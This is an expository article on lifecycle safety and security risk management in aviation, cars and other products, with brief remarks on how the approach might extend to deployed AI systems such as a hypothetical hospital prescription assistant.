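# Lifecycle safety management in aviation, cars and medical devices, and its extension to AI systems

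## What lifecycle safety management is

Lifecycle safety management is the continuous duty to find, reduce, monitor and correct a product's hazards, from design to retirement. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have this duty under law and technical standards, and regulators check how they carry it out. Some hazards appear only in use, so manufacturers must keep collecting reports of problems after sale and fix what the reports reveal. Over the past two decades, they have also had to deal with people who deliberately tamper with their products, mostly through software.

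The general method is much the same across industries. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe it in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. US weapons programmes follow a more detailed version, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E.

### Harm, hazard, risk and security

An automatic garage door is a simple machine that can illustrate these terms. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reported in *43 Children Die Parents Urged To Replace Unsafe Garage Door Openers* that 43 children died under such doors between 1982 and June 1989 while trying to get out of the garage as the door came down.

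Those deaths are the *harm*: injury to people, or serious damage to property or the environment. The *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad but possible conditions, in this case a closing door that cannot detect what is beneath it. On most days nobody is there and nothing happens, but the hazard exists all the same. (ISO/IEC define a hazard more loosely, as a potential source of harm, so that the sheer weight of the door would count.)

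*Risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. ISO/IEC divide likelihood into how often anyone is exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether the person can still escape. A two-year-old under a door is far less able to escape than an adult.

An electric eye that stops the door when something breaks its beam still leaves some risk, because the eye can fail or slip out of line. The risk that remains after protective measures are in place is called *residual risk*. It never reaches zero, which is why ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", and tie what is tolerable to the current values of society. They also discourage using "safety" as an adjective, and recommend that manufacturers write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A claim that a product is safe therefore always includes a judgement about how much risk people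 should accept.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes *safety*, which protects a system's surroundings from the system, from *security*, which protects the system from adversaries. Internet-connected garage doors need both. In *Nexx Smart Home Device*, an advisory of April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that one company had built fixed login credentials into its internet-connected door controllers. Anyone who extracted them could operate any customer's garage door. The company had not responded to CISA's requests to work on a fix, though CISA knew of no actual attacks. If a stranger did close a door this way, a working electric eye would still keep it from closing on a child.

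### Once round the cycle

The maker first sets out what the product is for, who will be near it, and how people will predictably misuse it. For example, a door manufacturer can foresee that children will race a closing door, even though it doesn't intend them to.

The next step is to search for hazards in installation, repair and disposal as well as ordinary operation. In an American weapons programme, the contractor and the government's program manager record every hazard they find in a shared tracking system, then rate its severity and probability. Under the Department of Defense definitions, severity runs from negligible (no lost work day and a loss under $100,000) to catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of $10 million). Probability runs from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level. A hazard that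 could kill, and is likely to do so at some time in the life of the item, rates high. The same hazard at the improbable level still rates medium, and training or warnings cannot change its rating to "eliminated".

ISO/IEC set a fixed order of preference for reducing risk, with design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last. They chose this order because experience shows that even good guards fail or get bypassed, and that people do not follow instructions. The American garage-door rules, which CPSC announced in *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992), used more than one of these measures. From January 1993, every new opener for the US market needed either an external sensor, such as an electric eye, or a wall button that someone must hold down until the door has closed. Every new opener also needed a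 warning sticker. CPSC asked owners to test the reversing mechanism every month, which is the weakest of these measures because it depends on people remembering.

Before release, someone must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone else should check. The garage-door maker runs the tests, certifies the opener with a label and keeps the test records. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a standards organisation, writes the requirements. When UL revises them, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must add the revision to the federal rule unless it objects within 30 days, as it explains in *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2016). Weapons programmes have a more formal process, in which a designated authority must accept each known risk before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the future users must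 also agree.

After release, the program office updates the hazard tracking system with accident data, user feedback, and changes to the equipment or how people use it. If the evidence shows that a risk is higher than previously thought, the earlier acceptance lapses and the authority must decide again whether to accept it. The program office also gives its hazard analyses to investigators of serious accidents. For garage doors, the regulator does most of the monitoring. *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* reports that CPSC staff identified several incidents in which children became trapped under partly open doors.

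The next step is to correct the design. The 2016 rule allows a garage door to operate unattended only if an alarm sounds and flashes for five seconds before the door moves. However, new rules mostly apply to new products, and thousands of old openers remain installed. For the oldest ones, CPSC could only urge families with young children to disconnect them. The military standard covers disposal as well as every earlier phase.

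### Random and systematic failures

Products fail in two ways, and the lifecycle treats them differently. A *random failure* comes from parts wearing out at a measurable rate. For example, under the 2016 rule, the switch in a garage door's protection circuit must survive at least 100,000 cycles, or about 27 years at ten cycles a day, and the door must stay stopped when the switch fails. Engineers can measure how long such switches last, calculate how often one will fail, and add a second switch if that rate is too high.

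A *systematic failure* comes from a design flaw and recurs whenever the same conditions arise. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. Replacing the unit does not remove the failure, because the new unit has the same flaw.

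Software fails only in this second way, because code does not wear out. Khlaaf gives the example of two threads in a program that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The fault recurs whenever the timing does. The Department of Defense therefore does not use failure rates for software. Its engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has over the equipment, and the result determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the code. Other industries use a similar grade, called the integrity level.

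According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the functional safety firm exida, the standards committees decided to include random failures in the probability calculation but exclude systematic ones, because they thought a design change could fix those permanently. So the calculated failure rate for a device with a lot of software may cover little more than its hardware.

Trained AI models are like software in this respect, with an added difficulty. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can rewrite it, but inspecting a trained model's design does not reveal its behaviour because, as Khlaaf puts it, the design determines how the model learns and not what it will learn.

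A language model's error rate depends on the questions as well as the model, even though its errors can look random. The model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and a tester can run ten thousand questions and report a real error rate for them. But suppose the model goes wrong whenever a message mentions a drug by an obsolete brand name. It will seem very reliable in a clinic where one message in 10,000 does so, but will fail constantly in a clinic whose older patients use that name every day. Every copy of the model will fail in the same way.

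### Why deliberate attack upsets the calculation

Someone who knows about the obsolete brand name can also put it in every message. According to a second Electropedia entry, *systematic failure* (2015), people can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. The entry presumably refers to test engineers, but an attacker does the same thing.

Classical safety analysis rests heavily on multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. Certain one-piece garage doors, for example, must have two additional protection devices that work independently of each other. Suppose that each fails once in 10,000 times that it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

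1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that both devices report to one controller and that an intruder reprograms it to ignore them. Given that attack, the chance that both fail is close to certain. It hardly matters how good the individual devices are.

Even a small chance of attack can far exceed the original figure. If there is one chance in a million that an intruder has disabled both devices when they are needed, the overall probability of failure is about 1.01 in a million, roughly a hundred times the figure obtained by multiplication. To justify the original figure, an engineer would have to show that the chance of such an attack is well below one in 100 million, and nobody has the data to show that.

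Engineers have long known that a flood or the failure of a shared power supply can disable two channels at once, and they allow for it. Attacks are worse because attackers look for shared weaknesses. *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* (Thomas, 2015) notes that analysts may treat unlikely events as independent, but an attacker might be able to create any pattern of them. Attackers can also choose when to act. A door that closes at random will usually close when nobody is under it, but an attacker watching through a camera can wait until someone is.

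Attacks also undermine two other habits of safety engineering. Risk ratings treat likelihood and severity as separate quantities, but Menon and Vidalis (2021), in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, observe that worse consequences can make an attack more attractive and therefore more likely. Past experience also stops being a reliable guide. Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, describes an electrical protection device that malfunctions about once a year. An intruder disables it, the owner resets it, and the intruder returns the next day. The hazard now occurs daily, but the safety analysis still lists it as yearly.

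Ladkin concludes that engineers should not speak of the "probability" of an attack, because it depends on someone's motives and opportunities. They should instead ask how many barriers remain: whether anyone knows of the weakness, whether a working method of exploiting it exists, and whether there is a route into the system. But an industrial security standard that Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024) quote in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* still defines risk by the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. Ladkin seems right that a precise number would be spurious. A rough ranking is easier to defend, since a door that opens with a password hidden in a phone app is easier to attack than one with no network connection.

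The law has been slow to address this. Malm and colleagues report that machinery safety legislation and standards excluded sabotage because it was considered a matter for criminal law. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, whose transition period runs to 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect hardware and software against both accidental and intentional corruption.

### From a model to a deployed AI system

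The Department of Defense defines a system to include the hardware, software, people, data, facilities and services needed to perform a function in a stated environment. By that definition, a trained model is only a component. A *deployed AI system* is the model together with the software, tools, people and procedures around it in real use.

A hypothetical hospital uses a language model to read patient records and messages and draft prescription renewals for a clinician to approve. The harm is a patient taking the wrong drug or dose. The hazard is a wrong draft in the approval queue that looks routine. Whether the error reaches the patient depends on how many drafts the clinician has to review that afternoon, what the screen shows beside each one, and whether a pharmacist checks again. None of these factors is a property of the model. Another hospital that used the same model but let renewals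 go out without review would run a much greater risk, which is why Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

Responsibility is also divided between the *developer*, which trains the model, and the *deployer*, here the hospital or its software supplier, which puts it to use. The developer cannot see the approval queue, and the hospital has no view of how the model was made. A garage-door manufacturer, by contrast, can test the whole machine and knows which part to redesign when a child gets trapped. It is an open question which steps of the cycle still work for the hospital assistant, when no one party has access to the whole system and attackers can write some of the messages that the model reads.

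## How aviation treats a cyberattack as a safety hazard

Aviation regulators require the designer of an airliner to show that any fault that could destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show that for a cyberattack, so regulators have kept the scale that grades how bad an outcome would be and replaced the probability with a judgement about how hard the attack is to carry out.

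### The grades and their probabilities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aeroplanes. Engineers apply the scale to *failure conditions*, which are the effects of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in it. One example would be the loss of every airspeed reading while flying in cloud. More severe failure conditions must be rarer.

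| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew; some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
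| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A major failure condition that occurred at the highest rate allowed would happen about 900 times over the fleet's life, and a hazardous one about nine times. The expected number for a catastrophic one would be 0.09, so it would probably never happen.

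Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. They have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The FAA treats several failures as one if the designer cannot show that they are independent.

Engineers calculate the probability in the table by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. They can get the expected number of hydraulic pump failures from test and service records, but no records can give them that number for an attack, which, as Ladkin points out, depends on someone's motives and opportunities. That is probably why the FAA's guidance includes lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires among the "external events" designers should allow for, but not sabotage or other intentional acts.

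When the Boeing 787 made cyberattacks a practical concern, the FAA already had experience regulating other dangers whose likelihood it could not measure. The FAA does not think it feasible to quantify the chance that a pilot or mechanic makes a mistake, so specialists review whether the crew would notice a problem and have time to act. It requires particular design features for evacuation equipment, which people use in emergencies too varied to count. It relies on rigorous development to address errors in complex software, much as the Department of Defense does.

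### The Boeing 787 and the word "likelihood"

Older airliners kept their flight-critical computers on isolated networks. The 787 has one group of networks for flight control and navigation, another for the airline's business, and a third for passenger entertainment and internet access. No existing rule covered a design that could let outside systems reach the first two groups through wireless and satellite links and that allowed airlines to send new software to the aircraft electronically.

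In such cases the FAA can write a *special condition*, a rule for one aircraft design with a novel feature that the general rules do not cover. In its 2007 draft for the 787, the FAA told Boeing to protect the aircraft from unauthorised external access and to "minimize the likelihood" of certain harmful effects. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, objected to both requirements.

Airbus argued that the first part could mean zero tolerance, which only an aircraft with no outside connections could achieve. If some weaknesses could remain, Airbus asked what criteria would be used to judge them. The draft did not define likelihood. The effects it listed resembled the "major" grade, which suggested a limit of one in 100,000, but an attack might have far worse effects. Airbus also pointed out that an aircraft maker has no control over the threat, and asked when a risk would count as mitigated.

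The FAA (2007) agreed that Boeing should carry out a security threat analysis, and said it might have to judge remaining weaknesses case by case. The final conditions, only two sentences long, do not mention likelihood. They required Boeing to protect the two critical groups of networks from unauthorised outside sources, identify and assess the threats, and put protections in place against all adverse effects on safety. The FAA maintained that its intent had not changed, but it had dropped the one phrase that suggested a numerical likelihood. It also promised to work with industry on a general answer to the Airbus question.

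### The standards and the European risk assessment

That answer came from two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which publish matching documents. DO-326A sets out the security process that a manufacturer follows from the start of a project until it receives a *type certificate*, the regulator's approval of the design. RTCA describes DO-356A as the methods for carrying out that process. DO-355, *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness*, applies once the aircraft is in service and also covers ground equipment and ground computers that affect its security.

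All three deal with what the industry calls an *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction*. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) adopts the RTCA definition of this term, which is a human act that could affect the aircraft because someone without permission reads, alters, blocks or destroys its data or gets into the connections between its systems. The definition includes malware but excludes cutting a bundle of wires or jamming a radio signal. The FAA is also concerned only with attacks that could make the aircraft less safe, so these rules don't cover stealing card numbers from the payment terminal in the cabin unless the terminal gives access to a system that matters for flight.

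The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts these standards in *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", so a manufacturer may use another method if EASA agrees to it. In an invented case that illustrates the steps, a manufacturer wants airlines to send navigation data to parked aircraft over a wireless link.

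The manufacturer starts with the *security environment*, which is what it assumes about people and procedures outside the aircraft. It might assume that the airline locks its server room and vets the staff who prepare the data. It then lists the *assets* to protect, such as the navigation database, the computer that reads it and the digital keys used to verify that an update is genuine. Next, it traces the *attack paths*. An intruder could steal a technician's laptop, break into the airline's server or set up a false wireless network at the gate.

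For each path, the manufacturer works out the *safety consequences* using the failure grades described earlier. A corrupted database that shows a mountain several miles from its true position could lead to a crash, which is graded catastrophic. If the database fails to load, the flight leaves late but nobody is in danger.

The next step is to judge what level of threat could affect safety despite the protections already in the design. If the aircraft accepts any file in the right format, a passenger with a laptop might be able to attack it. If it accepts only files signed with a key that the manufacturer keeps offline, an attacker has to steal the key or find a flaw in the signature check. This judgment replaces probability in the risk calculation. EASA defines the risk as the severity of the outcome combined with the potential for attack or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking.

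The manufacturer then decides whether each risk is acceptable. If it is, the manufacturer writes a justification for the regulator, including how airlines will keep the risk at that level. If not, it proposes a further protection, builds it, evaluates how well it works and reassesses the risk, repeating these steps until every residual risk is acceptable. The evaluation combines analysis, inspections, reviews and tests of how the system copes with hostile inputs. Where necessary, testers also approach the system as an adversary would.

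There is still no fixed threshold for acceptable risk. EASA notes that a threat with a possible "major" effect may be unacceptable in a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat and the scenario, yet acceptable in a large helicopter. Airbus now has a procedure for deciding when a risk counts as mitigated, but the last step still depends on judgement, and competent engineers could disagree about it.

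Security measures can themselves have flaws, so *security assurance levels* set how rigorously a designer must develop and check each one, much as integrity levels do for ordinary functions. In the invented case, the signature check would need a high level because so much depends on it. EASA allows a supplier to have equipment approved with assurance levels already assigned to its security measures. The aircraft's designer can then take credit for those levels, subject to its own assessment of the whole aircraft, because a strong security measure on one component does little if an attacker can reach the same data through another.

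The difficulty of an attack also changes over time. A pump's failure rate stays much the same from one year to the next, but an attack that needs an expert today may need only a downloaded program once someone publishes the method. EASA therefore expects the designer to keep assessing threats that were not in the original analysis, and to tell airlines and the authority when a new one is unacceptable. When an airline reports a fault, the designer should also consider whether someone caused it on purpose.

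### One aircraft design at a time

EASA added security to its general design rules in 2020. The FAA has continued to use special conditions, which it has applied to every new large aeroplane since the 787 and to relevant modifications of older ones. It issued 68 special conditions on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022.

The FAA set out the drawbacks of special conditions in August 2024, when it proposed to make the requirements permanent. Conditions written for one project at a time can differ from each other and from the European rules, so a manufacturer that sells in both the US and Europe may have to satisfy two sets of requirements. The FAA estimates that each special condition takes it about 170 hours of work and costs it $13,498, and it expects a general rule to save it only about $92,000 a year. It had no figures for manufacturers' savings, which could well be larger.

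The FAA's proposal covers large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify and assess the security risks from all intentional unauthorised electronic interactions, reduce them as far as safety requires, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. An advisory group of industry and government experts had unanimously recommended such a rule in 2016, and Congress told the FAA to consider it in 2018. Unlike EASA, the FAA left out small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which it considers the existing rules sufficient.

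The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) had expected the FAA to publish the rule before the first quarter of 2026. But on 1 June 2026, *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for review.

That same day, another special condition took effect. Honeywell wants to modify the Boeing 757-200, an airliner designed long before anyone thought of connecting one to the internet, so that airline networks, wireless devices and satellite services can reach electronics that used to be isolated. In *Special Conditions* (2026), the FAA imposed three requirements on the modification:

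1. Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronics from unauthorised outside sources, including any that get in through maintenance work.
2. It must identify and assess the threats and put effective protections in place.
3. It must give the airline procedures for keeping the aircraft safe, including after later modifications that could weaken the protections.

The first two closely follow the wording used for the 787 more than 18 years earlier. The FAA did not ask for comments in advance, because earlier rounds on the same text had drawn no substantive ones. The special condition is now effectively a general rule. Later in June the FAA issued another special condition for the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet, also modified by Honeywell. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026), it covers unauthorised access from inside the aircraft.

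Such short texts leave the detail to guidance and standards such as DO-326A. Where an aircraft's approval includes a special condition on network security, the operator also needs FAA authorisation for its own security programme, which the agency describes in *Operational Authorization of Aircraft Network Security Program* (2023). The programme sets out who may connect to the aircraft or load software, and how staff will recognise and recover from an intrusion.

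### A lock on a network port

When regulators find a dangerous defect in aircraft already in service, they issue an *airworthiness directive*, an order that owners must obey to keep flying the aircraft. Most concern physical faults such as cracks or worn parts. In January 2025 the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, issued one because people could plug into network ports on certain Bombardier business jets without authorisation. It classed this as an unsafe condition and ordered owners to fit locks.

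The FAA sent the same order directly to known American owners in July 2025, without waiting for public comment. In February 2026 it published the directive as a final rule, which binds everyone, including owners who had not received the order. The rule gave owners until 4 September 2026 to comply and affected an estimated 1,313 aircraft registered in the United States, at a cost of $887 each, or about $1.2 million in total (*The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes*, *National Law Review*, 2026).

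Neither regulator waited for an accident. As late as July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, knew of no successful cyberattack on an aircraft's flight electronics. They treated an open port that led to important systems as reason enough to act, as they would a crack in a wing spar before any wing had failed. The remedy was a simple physical barrier, but owners who waited for the final American deadline could fly with open ports for almost 20 months after the Canadian order.

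### From the aircraft to the organisation

The first step of the European assessment relies heavily on trust. For example, the manufacturer assumes that the airline locks its server room, but approval of an aircraft's design gives nobody the power to check this. Some attacks never touch the aircraft. If an intruder alters a maintenance company's records so that an overdue inspection appears complete, the aircraft is unsafe even though every computer on board works perfectly.

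The European Union addresses the safety risk from cyberattacks through Part-IS, a set of information security rules for aviation organisations. The rules have applied to designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and in full since 22 February 2026, when they also began to cover airlines, maintenance companies, flight schools, air traffic service providers and the authorities that supervise them. Each must run an information security management system, which involves looking for weaknesses in its own computers, suppliers and procedures that could affect flight safety, reducing those risks, and preparing to detect incidents and recover from them. A named senior manager answers for the system. An organisation can be exempted from much of this if it shows that its work poses no such risk to itself or to others.

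American evidence suggests that organisation is the harder part. In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026), GAO examined the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security at airports and airlines. TSA was working from a 2018 cybersecurity plan that no longer matched its parent department's strategy and did not set out which offices were responsible for what. The FAA had fully met only three of its seven objectives for protecting its own networks. Only one of the seven FAA offices that were supposed to monitor progress could show that it had done so.

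GAO also faulted the FAA's plan for *zero trust*, an approach in which a network checks every request for access, even from users already inside it. The plan fully matched three of the seven steps that US government guidance recommends, and lacked details for the FAA's research systems. The spending figures that the FAA reported to the White House budget office omitted a cybersecurity research programme. GAO made five recommendations, and the departments in charge of the two agencies accepted them all.

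For aircraft certification, by contrast, GAO found that the FAA's process matched every good practice on GAO's list. A good match was to be expected, because GAO drew up the list partly from DO-326A, a standard that the FAA already accepts as a way to comply with its special conditions. GAO assessed the design of the process, not how well a particular aircraft would resist an attack.

In September GAO published a second report, also called *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), on threats to aircraft communications. The threats include jamming, which the industry's definition of an attack excludes. GAO also found that the applications pilots and controllers use to exchange text messages have weak authentication and encryption, so an attacker could send a pilot a false message cancelling a clearance. Airbus had raised a similar concern in 2007, asking whether an aircraft should trust an existing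 text link that had no security requirements. The FAA replied that applicants should evaluate each connection. But an aircraft maker cannot secure a shared message system alone, because the ground equipment has to change too.

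## How carmakers rate failures and attacks

Aviation regulators grade faults and attacks on one severity scale, but carmakers analyse them separately. They use ISO 26262 for dangers from faults in a car's electronics and software, and ISO/SAE 21434 for dangers from attackers. ISO and the engineering society SAE International published the second standard in 2021. The same danger can fall under both standards. For example, either a programming error or an attacker could make a car brake hard by itself on a motorway.

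### Braking caused by a software fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a car could behave dangerously and rate each one in the situations where it might happen. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) did this for the US road safety regulator in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. They found nine hazards in a typical brake system with anti-lock brakes and stability control. One was unintended deceleration, in which the car slows more sharply than the driver or another vehicle system has commanded. This happens, for example, if the brake computer raises the pressure at all wheels when neither the driver nor another system has requested braking.

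To describe where a hazard might strike, they combined speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians into 201 driving situations. ISO 26262 then calls for three ratings:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (deaths, or injuries that people may not survive).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4, and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time rates E4.
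- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3, and measures how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. They include people outside the car.

Sudden braking on a motorway rates S3 for severity because a lorry may hit the car from behind. It rates E4 for exposure because people often drive on motorways. It rates C3 for controllability because the driver cannot release brakes that the pedal did not apply, and the driver behind has only a moment to react.

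A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level*, from A (the least rigorous development) to D (the most rigorous). Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The table amounts to simple addition. If none of the ratings is zero, a total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. The motorway example scores

3 + 4 + 3 = 10,

which is level D. No other combination reaches it. Becker and colleagues also gave unintended deceleration a D, since the standard makes engineers keep the worst result from any situation.

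A deadly hazard can get a low level if it arises only in rare circumstances. In another example, a driver swerves and brakes hard at high speed, and a fault keeps the stability control from activating. The severity is S3 and the controllability C3, but drivers seldom make such a manoeuvre, so the exposure is only E2 and the result is level B. The level also depends on what else still works. A brake fault that makes a car veer off course may get a lower level than a steering fault that does the same, because the driver can still steer after a brake fault.

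### Braking caused by a remote attacker

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. The pair got in through the unit that handles entertainment and communications, and could then manipulate the brakes, acceleration and steering, according to Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*. Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, report that the demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles for a software update.

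The ISO/SAE 21434 analysis is called *threat analysis and risk assessment*, or TARA. It starts by listing what needs protecting, such as the integrity of the commands that reach the brakes. In *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, Bühl suggests listing something only if an engineer can say in one sentence which of its properties an attacker could violate, what would follow, and who would suffer.

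The *damage scenario* is what would follow. In this example, the car stops abruptly on a motorway and the vehicles behind run into it. Engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts on road users, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Here, the safety impact is severe.

The next step is to trace the *attack path*, which in this case runs from the phone network through the communications unit and an internal gateway to the brakes. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) works through a similar path from an example in the draft standard, in which an intruder enters through the navigation computer and switches off the headlamps at night. The paper rates each factor by the most demanding step in the path, so a path that needs an expert at any point counts as needing an expert.

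Carmakers, like aviation regulators, rate how hard an attack is instead of how probable it is. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, explains that a motivated attacker will act as soon as the effort is within their means, so effort is what should be measured. ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods. The most detailed one assigns points for five kinds of difficulty, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out in full. The last two columns below apply that scale to two invented attackers.

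| Factor | Points | First attacker | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17; longer 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
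| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **4** |

The first attacker is an expert who buys a car of the same model and spends five months studying its software with laboratory equipment. The imitator reads the published method and repeats it within a week on an ordinary laptop. Both rely on public information and can reach the target car at any time through the phone network.

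An attack's feasibility is rated high if its points total 0 to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. The first attack, with 27 points, has very low feasibility, and the imitator's, with 4 points, has high feasibility.

The last calculation combines impact and feasibility into a *risk value* from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. So if someone publishes the method for a severe attack and its feasibility goes from very low to high, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 even though the car and the attack are the same.

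The manufacturer must then decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021), which presents a rating method designed to comply with the standard, argues that risk values of 1 and 2 are acceptable in most cases. On that view, a manufacturer who considered only the first attacker could have left the path open.

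Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks that involve tampering with hardware as if the attacker were an imitator, unless there is evidence that each car would need the full effort again. Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, long enough for an attack method to become known. The same reasoning seems to apply to remote attacks, where an imitator doesn't need to touch the car.

### Where the two analyses meet and part

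The safety and security analyses share the severity scale. Dantas and colleagues note that the safety part of the impact rating has to come from ISO 26262, so S3 becomes "severe", S2 becomes "major", and so on down the scale. This saves work, but security analysts then depend on severity ratings from another department. Bühl, of itemis, recommends that the two teams agree on the scale before rating any collisions.

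The attack analysis has no counterpart to exposure, which measures how often the car is in a dangerous situation. In the swerving example, low exposure brought a potentially fatal hazard down to level B. But an intruder's program that is already in the car can wait until the sensors show a hard swerve and then switch off the stability control, so it no longer helps that drivers seldom swerve. The "window of opportunity" measures only how easily the attacker can get at the car. The lack of an exposure rating matters most for rare situations, where low exposure reduces the rating in the failure analysis. It hardly matters for sudden braking on a motorway, because exposure is already at its maximum.

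A high integrity level doesn't protect a part against attack either. Some safety-critical chips run the same program on two cores and compare the results to detect an error in one core. Breier and Hou cite an experiment in which such chips, certified to level D, were vulnerable to deliberate interference, for example with their power supply. As with the garage door's two protection devices, an attacker can try to defeat both cores at once.

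Security measures can also make a car less safe. For example, authenticating every message the brakes receive takes time, but the safety engineers may have assumed that messages arrive immediately. Dantas and colleagues list such delays among the things to check whenever someone adds a security measure.

### Braking when nothing is broken

Now suppose the car brakes on the motorway because its camera software has mistaken a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. The system is not good enough at telling shadows from obstacles, even though every part works, the program runs as written, and nobody has tampered with it.

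ISO 21448 covers *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for slow-moving self-driving vehicles, assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, and performance limits and what it calls functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for conditions that expose a weakness, such as low sun or an unusual load on a lorry, and try to reduce the number of dangerous conditions they don't yet know about. They can improve the sensors or software, or narrow the *operating limits*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, for instance by disabling automatic steering in heavy rain.

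This category probably matters most for machine learning. An engineer can find and correct faults in an ordinary brake controller by comparing it with its written specification. But nobody can write down what every possible obstacle looks like, so developers train a model on examples instead. If the model misreads something the examples didn't cover, there is no departure from a specification to correct. A team could develop the software around the model to level D and still have a car that brakes for shadows. The hospital assistant that goes wrong over an obsolete brand name has the same kind of weakness. Carmakers now also have a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

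Attackers can exploit these weaknesses too. Fowler and Maple collected 27 cyber incidents involving vehicles already on sale. They range from mileage fraud in 1996 to a 2021 case in which researchers showed that a thief could pair a new key with one model of luxury car. In one case from 2020, projected "ghost" images made cars react to things that weren't there. This attack requires no password or access to the car's software, so an analysis that covers only ways into the car's networks would miss it.

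### UN Regulation 155

Technical standards are not legally binding by themselves, but UN Regulation 155 makes the security analysis a legal requirement for *type approval*, the official approval of a vehicle design. Lautenbach and colleagues wrote in 2021 that 54 countries were expected to adopt the regulation within one to three years.

To obtain approval, the manufacturer needs a *cybersecurity management system*, a set of documented processes for finding and treating threats throughout a vehicle's life, including threats that emerge after sale. It must also assess the risks to the vehicle itself. The authorities look at the organisation as well as its product, as under the European Part-IS rules in aviation. An annex lists threats that the risk assessment must consider. Breier and Hou mention three: the extraction of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development, and tampering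 with the electronics. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates.

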